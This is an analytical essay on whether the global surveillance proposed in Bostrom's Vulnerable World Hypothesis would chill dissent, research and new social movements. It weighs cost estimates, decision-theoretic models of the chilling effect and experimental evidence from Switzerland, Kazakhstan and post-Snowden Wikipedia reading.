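# Would the Surveillance Needed to Enforce Permanent Technology Bans Deter Dissent, Research and New Social Movements?

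## The monitoring that permanent technology bans are said to need

A permanent technology ban prohibits making or using a technology indefinitely, because the danger has no foreseeable end. Governments already restrict weapons-grade nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, mostly by tracking a limited number of laboratories, suppliers and states. Some writers on catastrophic risk think a future technology could be so destructive and so easy to use that governments would have to watch everybody instead. If people speak, inquire and organise less when someone may be watching, a society that monitors everyone could also lose criticism, unorthodox research and new movements that help it discover its mistakes.

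The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for universal monitoring in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

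### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's main illustration is a hypothetical change to the history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, had been enough.

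In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If he convinces the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure facilities, it must close university departments and force out staff and students without explaining why. Some of the excluded physicists work out the reason, and sooner or later one of them talks. Scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. The government can try to confiscate the glass and batteries used to make the bombs, but there are too many of them. In the outcome Bostrom calls optimistic, after several cities have burned, the authorities punish possession with execution and rely on paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. In the other outcome, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

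The general claim behind the story is the vulnerable world hypothesis: if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. The default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and he defines it by three features:

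1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake.
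3. *Diverse motivations.* People and governments have the whole recognisable human range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be confident that it is false. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to turn up even if the default condition persists. He treats the two as ends of a continuum and points out that nobody can test either in the usual way, because both concern every technology that could ever exist. Physics alone does not settle the matter either, since whether a given molecule can start a pandemic,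 for instance, depends on the immune systems it meets.

Surveillance of individuals would help with some of these dangers more than others. If great powers stand to gain from a nuclear first strike, the danger comes from governments. When millions of people each do a little damage, as with greenhouse gases, the authorities can usually hold polluters to account afterwards. An experiment could also destroy the world without anyone intending harm. The case for watching everyone rests mainly on what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one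 small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But civilisation would probably not last long if they could use that year to release a pathogen that kills billions.

### Why secrecy, restricted access and deterrence fall short

Each of the ordinary safeguards works against some dangers, but Bostrom argues that none works against all of them and that even together they fail in the worst cases.

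Secrecy fails because one person can end it. If 300 researchers know a dangerous fact and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one will is about 95 per cent. Some would publish on principle, believing that openness helps people defend against the danger or that a government is unaccountable when its grounds for drastic policy are secret. Even if all 300 kept the secret, others could still make the same discovery.

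Controlling materials and equipment is more promising, and Bostrom recommends it for parts of biotechnology, but it works only if the weapon requires something scarce. Controls are impractical when the ingredients are already everywhere or too much of the economy uses them.

Deterrence fails for a different reason. It works only on people who mind being caught. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which in a world of 8.2 billion means upwards of 8,000 people. He doubts that education or moral improvement could shrink the group enough to matter. He estimates that halving it would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many willing attackers a future technology would require. A figure like that follows if the number required is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude,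 from one person upwards. The chance that the group is large enough then grows with the logarithm of its size, so shrinking it from 8,000 people to 4,000 lowers that chance by about 8 per cent.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats the residual as fixed. He argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people, and names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. Surveillance that slides towards totalitarianism could therefore enlarge the group it is meant to stop. The mechanism is plausible, but the example is fictional and Ćirković doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The logarithmic relationship assumed above also weakens the objection somewhat, since doubling the residual raises the risk by the same 8 per cent or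 so, and a tenfold increase raises it by about a quarter. The objection is stronger if the monitoring misses some attackers, because a larger residual then means that more of them get through.

Ćirković's other proposal is to map the space of possible technologies in advance, so that societies can identify the most dangerous ones and avoid developing them. This would make bans more precise, but someone would still have to enforce them. A map of the most dangerous discoveries is also an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from spreading true information.

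The remaining option is preventive policing, which means stopping the act before anyone carries it out. For the worst weapons, it would have to cover every country. Bostrom argues that if one malicious user could release a pathogen that kills billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack continuous surveillance and control, or some other means of preventing misuse with near-perfect reliability. Even if a state refused because it values personal freedom or its constitution protects privacy, he would consider it a "delinquent" member of the international community, comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He expects that effective global governance would be needed to bring such states into line. A person who disliked being monitored would then have no unmonitored country to move to.

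### What makes the ban permanent

Banning a technology does not erase the knowledge of how to make it. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, that knowledge outlasts even the collapse of society, because survivors pass it on or, if they forget it, physicists rediscover it once they resume their work. Bostrom says such a vulnerability closes when it becomes reasonably affordable to stop the weapon from doing unacceptable damage, or when people lose the ability to make it. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable, and he thinks adequate protection against nuclear explosions may be impossible.

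How long the monitoring would have to last therefore depends on the prospects for defence. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that good vaccines or protective equipment could meet a biological black ball without any surveillance, provided they are cheap enough relative to the attack. A reader replied that this misses the definition, because a technology that protective equipment could handle would not devastate civilisation by default. The essayist answered that surveillance is then necessary only because the definition has made it so. Both have a point, and Bostrom's talk of vulnerabilities closing largely reconciles them, because defences can end the danger but something else must hold it back until people everywhere have them. Another commenter noted that this could take a long time even after an antidote is invented, since a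 defence may have to work everywhere all the time to stop an attacker who may need to succeed only once, in one place.

The monitoring might also have to begin early. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain how anyone might misuse it the next. That would leave hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. Bostrom concludes that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the discovery, even if only on standby. So it would start before anyone could identify the technology that justified it, and it might never be safe to switch off.

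It also matters whether a ban covers research or only destructive acts. Bostrom rejects a general halt to research, which he thinks is unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Universal surveillance appeals to him partly because science could continue while the police stopped destructive acts. But the police would have to intercept anyone who *begins preparing* such an act, and he leaves open whether they could distinguish those preparations from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. The early steps in making a bomb from glass and wire, or a pathogen with ordinary laboratory tools, might look much like a hobby or a legitimate experiment.

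### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, which AI software interprets in real time, classifying the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens.

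The officer can ask the wearer through the tag for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a rapid-response unit or a drone. A wearer who persists after repeated warnings faces arrest or some other penalty. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles. The system blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human overseers monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

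Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose, as a reminder of the full range of ways such a system could be used, and he says the details are only illustrative. The authorities would not need to break encryption, because the cameras would capture what people typed and what appeared on their screens. Private messages, drafts and reading would all pass through the classifier. Redaction limits who learns the wearer's name, and at what stage, but the software still has to analyze the wearer's conduct.

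He also argues that this may soon be affordable. If the cost of monitoring one person for a year falls to around US$140, the whole world could be under continuous surveillance for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether the total is below 1 per cent depends on how one measures GDP. The United Nations, in *Growing at a slower pace* (2019), put the world population at 7.7 billion in the year Bostrom's paper appeared, so monitoring everyone would have cost $1.08 trillion a year. For 2026 the US Census Bureau, in *World Population Day* (2026), projected 8.2 billion people, which raises the cost to $1.15 trillion. The table compares these costs with world output from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), where the 2026 figures are projections.

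| Year and measure of GDP | World output | Cost at $140 a head | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, market exchange rates | $88.5 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 1.22% |
| 2019, purchasing power parity | $140.6 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 0.77% |
| 2026, market exchange rates | $126.3 trillion | $1.15 trillion | 0.91% |
| 2026, purchasing power parity | $222.8 trillion | $1.15 trillion | 0.52% |

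Purchasing power parity corrects for the fact that the same goods cost less in some countries than in others. The World Bank's *The size of the world economy in 2019* explains that comparisons at exchange rates understate economies with low prices, most of them developing ones. The World Bank's estimate for 2019 is $133 trillion, a little lower than the IMF's, which makes the bill 0.81 per cent of world output. So Bostrom's claim held in 2019 at purchasing power parity but failed at exchange rates, where the price would have had to drop to about $115. Neither measure is quite right for this purpose, because exchange rates suit cameras and chips, which trade at world prices, while purchasing power parity suits the wages of monitoring staff, which follow local prices.

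On the 2026 figures the claim holds either way, though partly because of inflation. If the $140 is in 2019 money, and one scales up output, measured at exchange rates, by only the IMF's real growth rates, the share is about 1.1 per cent. The claim is therefore right to within about a fifth, and a world that wanted the system at that price could pay for it. The burden would be very unequal, however. In 2019, according to the World Bank, five economies in Sub-Saharan Africa had consumption of less than $950 a head, and $140 is more than a seventh of that. Since one unmonitored state could undo the protection, richer countries would presumably have to cover much of the bill.

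The $140 is the weaker part of the estimate. Bostrom uses it as a condition, not a forecast, and does not say what the system would cost now or when the price might fall that far. The $140 comes to 38 cents per person per day, which would have to cover the device, the officers, and the transmission and analysis of round-the-clock video.

He adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall, by nearly eliminating many forms of crime and so reducing spending on police, courts and prisons. That saving exists only if the authorities use the system against ordinary crime, which fits poorly with the much narrower purpose he says the argument supports.

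### Bostrom's caveats

That purpose is to be able to suppress, with extreme reliability, activities "very strongly disapproved of by a very large supermajority" of the population. His argument supports other increases in state power only so far as they help create this ability. Such activities plainly include destroying a city, but not joining an unpopular movement or publishing an unwelcome finding. This limit applies to what the authorities may stop, but the tag still records everything.

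Bostrom's conclusion is also weaker than many readers have taken it to be. He says the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He declines to judge whether the changes would be desirable all things considered. In the Effective Altruism Forum exchange, readers accused the essayist of turning an analysis into a recommendation. The essayist pointed to the policy implications at the head of Bostrom's paper, which state that a general capacity to deal with inventions that hand mass destruction to individuals would need ubiquitous real-time surveillance worldwide. Both readings have some support in the text, since Bostrom asserts that such a capacity requires universal surveillance but not that the world should,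 on balance, acquire it. Nielsen reads the panopticon as an extreme measure, best considered only if the hypothesis is very probably true and a catastrophic technology is imminent, and doubts that even then the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks.

Bostrom himself names several possible harms. Better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, leaving people with unpopular beliefs without the protection of anonymity. If people think that everything they say and do is on the record, they might become more guarded and "blandly conventional", avoiding anything provocative that could attract an outrage mob or hurt their prospects. And if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might never permit the experiments that would show a better way. He presents these harms as possibilities, says they are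 already well known, and leaves others to estimate their size.

### The argument to be tested

Together, the case for universal monitoring and the worry about its effects form an argument with five premises. Bostrom asserts a conditional version of the first and raises the second as a possibility. He touches on parts of the third and fourth. The fifth is stronger than his own view, because he thinks narrower measures would protect against some dangerous technologies, though not all.

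1. Permanent bans on some possible technologies can hold only if the authorities watch everyone, everywhere and continuously.
2. People who believe that they are being watched give up some lawful acts as well as forbidden ones.
3. The lawful acts they give up include dissent, unorthodox research and the first steps of new social movements.
4. When the monitoring is global and permanent, nothing makes good the loss, because nobody can move beyond its reach or wait for it to end.
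5. Narrower monitoring, aimed only at the dangerous capability, cannot enforce the bans and avoid the loss.

If all five are true, a society that enforces such bans loses some of its ability to find and correct its own errors, possibly including errors about what it has banned.

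## What a chilling effect is and how it arises

A chilling effect occurs when people give up or change a lawful activity because they fear how a law, a punishment or surveillance might affect them. The term covers only things they would otherwise have done, so cameras at a protest do not chill someone who never wanted to attend.

The phrase "chilling effect" comes from American law. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces it to a 1951 article by Paul Freund. The US Supreme Court then used the idea to strike down several anti-communist statutes. A classic case is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), about an Alabama libel law that in effect required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan reasoned that critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", holding back even true statements because they doubted they could prove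 them in court or feared the expense of trying.

Later definitions differ over whose actions can cause a chilling effect. Youn (2013) confines the term to government action that indirectly deters people from exercising their free-speech rights. Open Society Foundations' *The Concept of Chilling Effect* (2021) also starts from state action, but includes informal consequences such as threats and smear campaigns. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) adds monitoring by companies and extends the idea to everyday acts such as entering a search query. The broader definitions suit universal surveillance better, because someone wearing Bostrom's tag might fear arrest, but might just as easily fear that an employer or neighbour will one day see the footage.

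Officials sometimes chill speech on purpose, though Youn's word "indirect" could suggest that they do so only by accident. According to *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's book on the subject, two-thirds of US states passed deliberately vague anti-sedition laws between 1917 and 1921 to suppress the labour movement. So the test for a chilling effect is whether the act people gave up was lawful, whatever the officials intended.

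### Hard cases and near neighbours

Suppose the authorities use Bostrom's system to look for anyone making a particular explosive. A chemist cancels a lawful experiment on a related compound because she thinks the software might flag it as bomb-making. A man who had planned to make the bomb gives up because he expects to be caught. Only the chemist has experienced a chilling effect, because deterring the man was the purpose of the ban. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978), still the leading legal account, makes the same distinction between "benign deterrence" and the "invidious" chilling of protected activity.

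The chemist's case is harder if she doesn't know whether her experiment is legal. If it is legal, cancelling it still counts as a chilling effect, even if officials welcome the extra safety margin. They could write that margin into law by banning work on related compounds too. The ban itself would then stop her experiment, and the chilling effect would shift to chemists working just outside the new boundary.

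If she starts work and an officer stops her by mistake, that is closer to censorship, in which an authority blocks the act. With a chilling effect, the person could have gone ahead but chose not to, so there is no order to appeal and usually no record that anything was lost.

Monitoring can lead to preference falsification, which means stating a view in public that differs from one's private view. The chemist would be falsifying her preferences if she praised the ban while privately thinking it foolish, whereas just keeping quiet about it would be self-censorship. But people also hide their opinions when no government is watching. Festic and colleagues distinguish the chilling effect from the "spiral of silence", a theory in which people keep quiet because they fear social isolation.

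A measure of how much surveillance chills speech should separate fear of the government from other reasons for staying silent. The American Enterprise Institute's *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (2025) describes a survey from August 2025 in which 65 per cent of Americans said they were afraid to speak freely. The most common reasons were fear of violence (42 per cent), tension with family and friends (37 per cent) and how others would perceive them (33 per cent). When the pollsters asked specifically about punishment or retaliation by the government, 27 per cent said they feared it. Some people in a monitored society would therefore stay silent even without the monitoring.

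Monitoring might even free some people to speak. Norton (2025) points out in *Fear and Free Speech* that people who fear physical attack also speak less or speak differently. A system that prevented such attacks could remove one chilling effect while creating another, but the authorities would have to use it against ordinary threats and assaults as well as weapons of mass destruction.

A chilling effect is also different from a loss of privacy. People who do not suspect a hidden camera lose privacy but behave as usual, and a dummy camera can change behaviour even though it records nothing. The historian Quentin Skinner, whom Penney cites, describes a further complaint: seventeenth-century writers held that merely knowing one lives under arbitrary power limits one's liberty. That complaint would stand even if nobody changed their behaviour.

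American courts have struggled with chilling effects caused by surveillance alone. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and businesspeople told the Supreme Court that they were avoiding confidential conversations because the government might be listening. The Court ruled that they had no standing to sue, partly because they could not show that anyone had intercepted their calls. The law review article *Chill* objects that the National Security Agency does not tell people when it intercepts their calls, and that the plaintiffs' injury was the loss of the conversations they had given up. The article is right that a chilling effect depends on what people believe, but this does not settle how reasonable a belief must be before a court should act on it.

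### A simple model of the decision

Schauer regarded the theory of chilling effects as a "branch of decision theory". Rational people who know their conduct is lawful must still allow for the chance that a fallible legal system will decide otherwise. Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner had made a similar point in 1974, writing that a vague criminal statute can burden lawful expression with an "expected punishment cost".

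In the simplest version, a person does a lawful act only if

*b* > *p* × *C*

where *b* is the benefit of the act to that person after ordinary costs, *p* is the chance that the act will set off a false alarm, and *C* is what a false alarm would cost them. As an illustration, suppose that the chance is 1 in 1,000 and that the cost, counting lost time, legal bills and damage to reputation, is $50,000. The expected cost is $50, so people give up every act that is worth less than $50 to them.

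Small risks add up over a long project. If an experiment takes 200 laboratory sessions, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a false alarm, it has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm and an expected cost of $10,000.

Whether surveillance deters an act depends on how much the act adds to a person's risk. If the software raised false alarms purely at random, staying at home would be no safer than going to the laboratory, so under the model nobody would have a reason to stay at home. The chill comes from errors that cluster around particular activities, as they probably would, because software that looks for bomb-making is more likely to confuse it with chemistry than with gardening.

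People also act on their own estimates of *p* and *C*. Someone who thinks the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100 will give up any activity worth less than $500 to them, even if the true chance is far lower. A more accurate detector reduces the chill only if people believe it is accurate.

Bostrom's officers could begin by asking the wearer a question through the tag, so many false alarms would do little harm. But rare, serious mistakes can still make up most of the expected cost of an act. A 1 in 20 chance of a query that costs $10 in time and annoyance adds 50 cents to that cost, while a 1 in 10,000 chance of an arrest that costs $200,000 adds $20.

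Under this model, harsh penalties would not stop the apocalyptic residual. They might deter less determined attackers, but they also raise *C* for anyone who fears a wrongful conviction. The authorities could lower *C* by compensating innocent suspects and clearing their records, and this would not make it easier for the residual to attack.

### Why acts that mainly benefit others are lost first

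In this model, people weigh the risk against their own benefit and ignore the act's value to everyone else. The table continues the illustration with an extra expected cost of $50 for each act.

| Lawful act | Worth to the person | Worth to others | Goes ahead? | Net value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evening with a chemistry kit | $40 | $0 | No | None |
| A test for a paying client | $400 | $100 | Yes | None |
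| Repeating a published experiment to check it | $30 | $5,000 | No | $4,980 |
| Joining a protest march | $20 | $2,000 | No | $1,970 |

The last column counts the $50 as a real cost. The hobbyist's evening was worth less than $50, so once the monitoring exists, cancelling the evening is no net loss. The cancelled replication and the missed march are large losses, and they fall almost entirely on other people. Among acts with the same total value, people first give up those that benefit them least personally. If an act has a total value of $1,000 and an expected cost of $50, the person taking the risk gives it up when their own share of the value is below 5 per cent.

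But scientists and protesters are rarely that selfish. The scientist will still repeat the experiment if she gives benefits to others just over 0.4 per cent of the weight she gives her own. The protester needs a little over 1.5 per cent. A modest amount of public spirit could therefore be enough for both to go ahead at this level of risk, though it would be enough for fewer people at a higher one. If the expected cost were $500, the two would need weights of 9.4 and 24 per cent. Institutions may also be more cautious than the people who work for them. A university might have to pay legal bills after a false alarm, but would capture little of what a replication is worth to other scientists.

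The entry for the march is more doubtful. Marching does not look much like making a bomb, so a detector that looked only for bombs should not add $50 to the expected cost of marching. It would do so only if people thought the authorities might also use the footage against protesters. If the model is right, a narrow and trusted monitor threatens research close to the banned technology far more than it threatens dissent.

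### Excessive caution and weak evidence

People can also respond to risk by changing how they do something. John Calfee and Richard Craswell (1984), whose argument Penney summarises, held that rational people who cannot predict what the law requires will "overcomply", taking more care than the law demands so as to reduce their risk of liability. The chemist might switch to a compound that looks less suspicious. If this makes the experiment worth $30 less to her but cuts the chance of a false alarm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, she saves $45 in expected costs, so she switches. The experiment still takes place, so a count of experiments would not show the loss, even if other scientists would have learned much more from the original compound.

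Dru Stevenson argued in 2005 that people who find legal sanctions unknowable may become careless rather than cautious. Extra care makes sense only if it noticeably lowers the risk, so alarms that seem arbitrary may change behaviour less than alarms that follow a rough pattern.

Louis Kaplow (2011) considered how much evidence a legal system should require before it punishes someone. A lower requirement deters more of the harmful acts but also chills more of the desirable ones. In his analysis, the best requirement depends on the balance between these effects, not on a fixed probability of guilt. This is troubling when one missed attacker could kill billions of people, because the balance then favours acting on weak evidence. Suppose a false alarm would cost an innocent chemist $50,000. If weaker evidence requirements raise her risk of one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, she will give up experiments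 worth up to $500 to her, instead of only those worth up to $50. The authorities could limit the damage by allowing a quick inspection on weak evidence while still requiring strong evidence for an arrest.

### Fear of exposure and the pull of convention

Penney thinks this kind of model misdescribes how people behave. He cites research, much of it on crime, which finds that people rarely know the law, often do not weigh costs against benefits, and respond only slightly to legal penalties. His own study found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles related to terrorism after Edward Snowden revealed American mass surveillance in 2013, although reading them was legal. Evidence about offenders may not apply to a chemist with a grant to protect and a legal department to consult. Penney also accepts that deterrence theory still helps where surveillance or enforcement is targeted. His criticism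 is stronger for casual reading and conversation.

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove kept the idea that surveillance deters people, but added other things they might fear, such as embarrassing disclosures and a place on a watch list. He compared the effect on society as a whole to pollution. If he is right, not recording people would help more than punishing only one narrow crime, which leaves much of the fear intact because a leaked recording can ruin someone who has done nothing illegal.

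Neil Richards, another privacy scholar, argues that the harm begins while ideas are still forming. He says people need "intellectual privacy", the freedom to read, think and talk in private. The cameras on Bostrom's tag would capture reading and unfinished drafts, so a wearer might avoid a strange idea long before deciding whether to publish it. The legal scholar Julie Cohen similarly expected that monitoring "every first move or false start" would push people's choices towards "the bland and the mainstream". On this view, defining the crime narrowly gives people little protection if the system examines everything to find it.

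The psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo offered a different explanation in 1975. As Festic and colleagues describe it, surveillance singles people out, and those who feel threatened try to become anonymous again by censoring what they say. A rival theory, reactance, predicts that people will assert a freedom more strongly when they feel someone is taking it away. To compare the two, White and Zimbardo asked people for their opinions on marijuana, varying separately whether they threatened to videotape them and send the tapes to the FBI, and whether they did any taping. Hacking With Care's *The “chilling effects” of surveillance on freedom of speech* (2014), a short account of the study, reports that surveillance inhibited speech and increased disrespect for the government and society.

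The FBI had an obvious interest in illegal drugs, so the experiment is a poor guide to whether people would talk less about marijuana near a detector that looked only for bombs. If people are frightened by being singled out, a tag that everyone wears might inhibit them less than a camera pointed at one person, at least until an officer starts asking questions. But the tag would also make it impossible to stay anonymous in a crowd.

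In Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, the eighteenth-century prison design from which Bostrom's system takes its name, inmates cannot tell when a guard is watching, so they behave as if one always is. They obey the rules they believe to be in force, which suggests that enforcing one narrow rule this way would produce obedience only to that rule. The philosopher Michel Foucault turned the prison into a model of how modern societies discipline people. His version suggests that people acquire a general habit of policing themselves. If so, the habit could extend to behavior that the original rule does not cover.

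Penney theorizes that chilling effects are a form of conformity. People who are unsure how to act do what they think others would do. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* names four things that strengthen this tendency: observation, uncertainty, personal threats, and the power of whoever is behind them. *The Conforming Effect*, an earlier article that also draws on social psychology, adds that watched people conform to group norms even when they are unaware of doing so. If so, some would sincerely deny that monitoring had affected them, and surveys would understate the chilling effect.

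Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which people behave more honestly or cooperatively near a picture of a pair of eyes, which cannot punish or record anyone. The finding is disputed. Stefanie Northover and colleagues found in two meta-analyses that such pictures do not make people more generous, but later work that Penney cites found effects on antisocial behaviour, and on donations when participants knew what others had given. Even if the effect is real, showing that people cheat less is weak evidence that they dissent less. The theory can also explain opposite results, since conformity can produce silence in one group and extreme opinions in another. To test it, researchers would have to identify the relevant norm in advance.

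Still, the theory predicts that even a monitor that punishes only one crime would make people more conventional in politics as well as in chemistry. A clear and narrow ban would remove some of the uncertainty, but people would still know that a powerful authority was watching. If the main cause is the fear of legal error that Schauer describes, the chill should instead be strongest close to the banned technology and fade as people's activities look less like it.

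## Dissent: how far monitored people fall silent

The theories based on fear of legal error and on pressure to conform both imply that people hold back some lawful speech when they think an authority is watching, but neither predicts how much. Two experiments published in 2026 measured the effect, and it was small in both.

### Two experiments with reminders

Festic and colleagues recruited 827 internet users, representative of German-speaking Switzerland, and sent them 19 prompts over six weeks in 2023. Each prompt contained a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject such as online dating or health apps. Each time, a participant had a 70 per cent chance of getting a version that drew attention to data collection. For example, one day's plain article covered a new abortion ban in American states, while the other version described women deleting period-tracking apps because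 they worried about how someone might use the data under the ban. Participants believed the study was about news consumption.

After reading, they rated how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the subject online, from 1 to 5. The surveillance version lowered the rating by 0.17 points. It also made people less likely, when asked, to search for information on the subject or answer a personal question about it. If half would have agreed to each request after the plain version, the estimates imply that about 47 per cent would search and 44 per cent would answer after the surveillance version.

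Because chance determined who read which version on which day, this is strong evidence that the articles caused the drop, but weaker evidence that a feeling of being watched caused it. Participants also rated statements such as "My every move is watched online", and the surveillance version raised those ratings by only 0.04, from an average of about 3.7 out of 5. If that general feeling accounted for the whole effect, a one-point increase in it would have to lower comfort by more than the scale's full width of four points. The articles more probably made a specific danger vivid. A story about frightened women deleting an app also differs from a story about a law in more than its mention of data, so part of the effect may have little to do with surveillance.

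The researchers also checked whether people who happened to draw more surveillance articles ended up less comfortable overall. These people were less comfortable searching, but the researchers found no such effect for sharing opinions or disclosing personal information. The two null results are weak evidence of no effect, because most participants drew about 13 surveillance articles, which left little variation to compare. For sharing opinions, comfort was an estimated 0.42 points lower with constant exposure than with none, and the margin of error included both zero and a fall twice as large.

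In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) tested political speech in Kazakhstan, where the government has a record of punishing it. In January 2022 the authorities killed hundreds of people and arrested thousands while putting down mass protests. In 2019 they had briefly made people install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic. Karpa surveyed 5,025 people in November 2023. One group first read that the government might be able to see what they did online, another read that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and a control group read only standard instructions. Karpa then asked all three groups whether each of these was justified: taking part in protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia's war in Ukraine. Respondents could also choose "prefer not to answer".

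In the control group, about 30 per cent declined to answer each question. The surveillance reminder raised this by 3.3 percentage points on average, but had no effect on a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week. Most of the increase came from the question about protest. The effect was not statistically significant for the question about sanctions, and only marginally significant for the one about the war.

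The answers suggest that the reminder silenced supporters of protest more than opponents. After it, the share of people who called protest justified fell by 2.5 points, from 32.3 per cent, while the share who called it unjustified fell by 1.4 points, from 39.1 per cent. About one in 13 supporters therefore dropped out of the count, against one in 27 opponents. Karpa does not test this difference and it could be noise, but it is what one would expect if supporters had more to fear.

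Among people who followed foreign media, the reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 among everyone else. Karpa attributes the difference to better-informed people having a clearer idea of which opinions are dangerous. But followers of foreign media were also about 12 points more likely to answer without the reminder, after adjusting for other differences. The others may already have been refusing so often that a reminder could add little, and Karpa accepts that the experiment cannot rule this out. Either way, the reminder mostly silenced people who had sources the government did not control.

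The promise of encryption changed refusals by 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, or that the promise read too much like the ordinary instructions. Respondents may also not have believed the promise, which would matter to anyone trying to design a monitor that people trust.

Public support for monitoring does not seem to prevent self-censorship. Karpa cites the World Values Survey, in which 60.6 per cent of people in China said the government should have the right to monitor emails and other online exchanges, compared with 31.6 per cent in Kazakhstan. Yet other research finds a great deal of self-censorship in China, and some of those who expressed approval may have been hiding their real views. A large majority in favour of Bostrom's system would therefore not show that people felt free to speak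 under it.

### Reading and searching after Snowden

Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency (NSA), which began to appear in June 2013, gave researchers a chance to study what people did rather than only what they said in surveys.

In a 2016 study, Penney counted monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose articles that matched the keywords the US Department of Homeland Security listed under "terrorism" for monitoring social media, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of about 19 per cent.

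An average cannot separate a sudden drop from a decline that was already under way, so Penney also fitted this equation:

views = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × month + *b*₂ × after + *b*₃ × months since June 2013 + error

Here "after" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. The coefficient *b*₂ measures the immediate change in views, and *b*₃ measures the change in their monthly trend. With all 48 articles included, views dropped immediately by 995,085, about a third of the total for May 2013. The trend remained upward and did not change significantly.

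One article distorted these figures. The page on Hamas usually drew about 72,000 views a month, but it drew 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. With that page excluded, the immediate drop was 693,617 views, or 24 per cent, and the trend went from a rise of 41,421 views a month to a fall of 26,092. Penney reads this as consistent with a long-term and possibly permanent chilling effect. Excluding the page is reasonable, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on how that one article out of 48 is treated.

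The drop also overstates the change specific to the terrorism articles, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 per cent in the same month, by Penney's count. That leaves some 10 percentage points. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 presumably sent many readers to articles about terrorism, so part of even this remaining fall could be a return to normal. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid the topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average rating was 2.62 out of 5, slightly below the middle of the scale.

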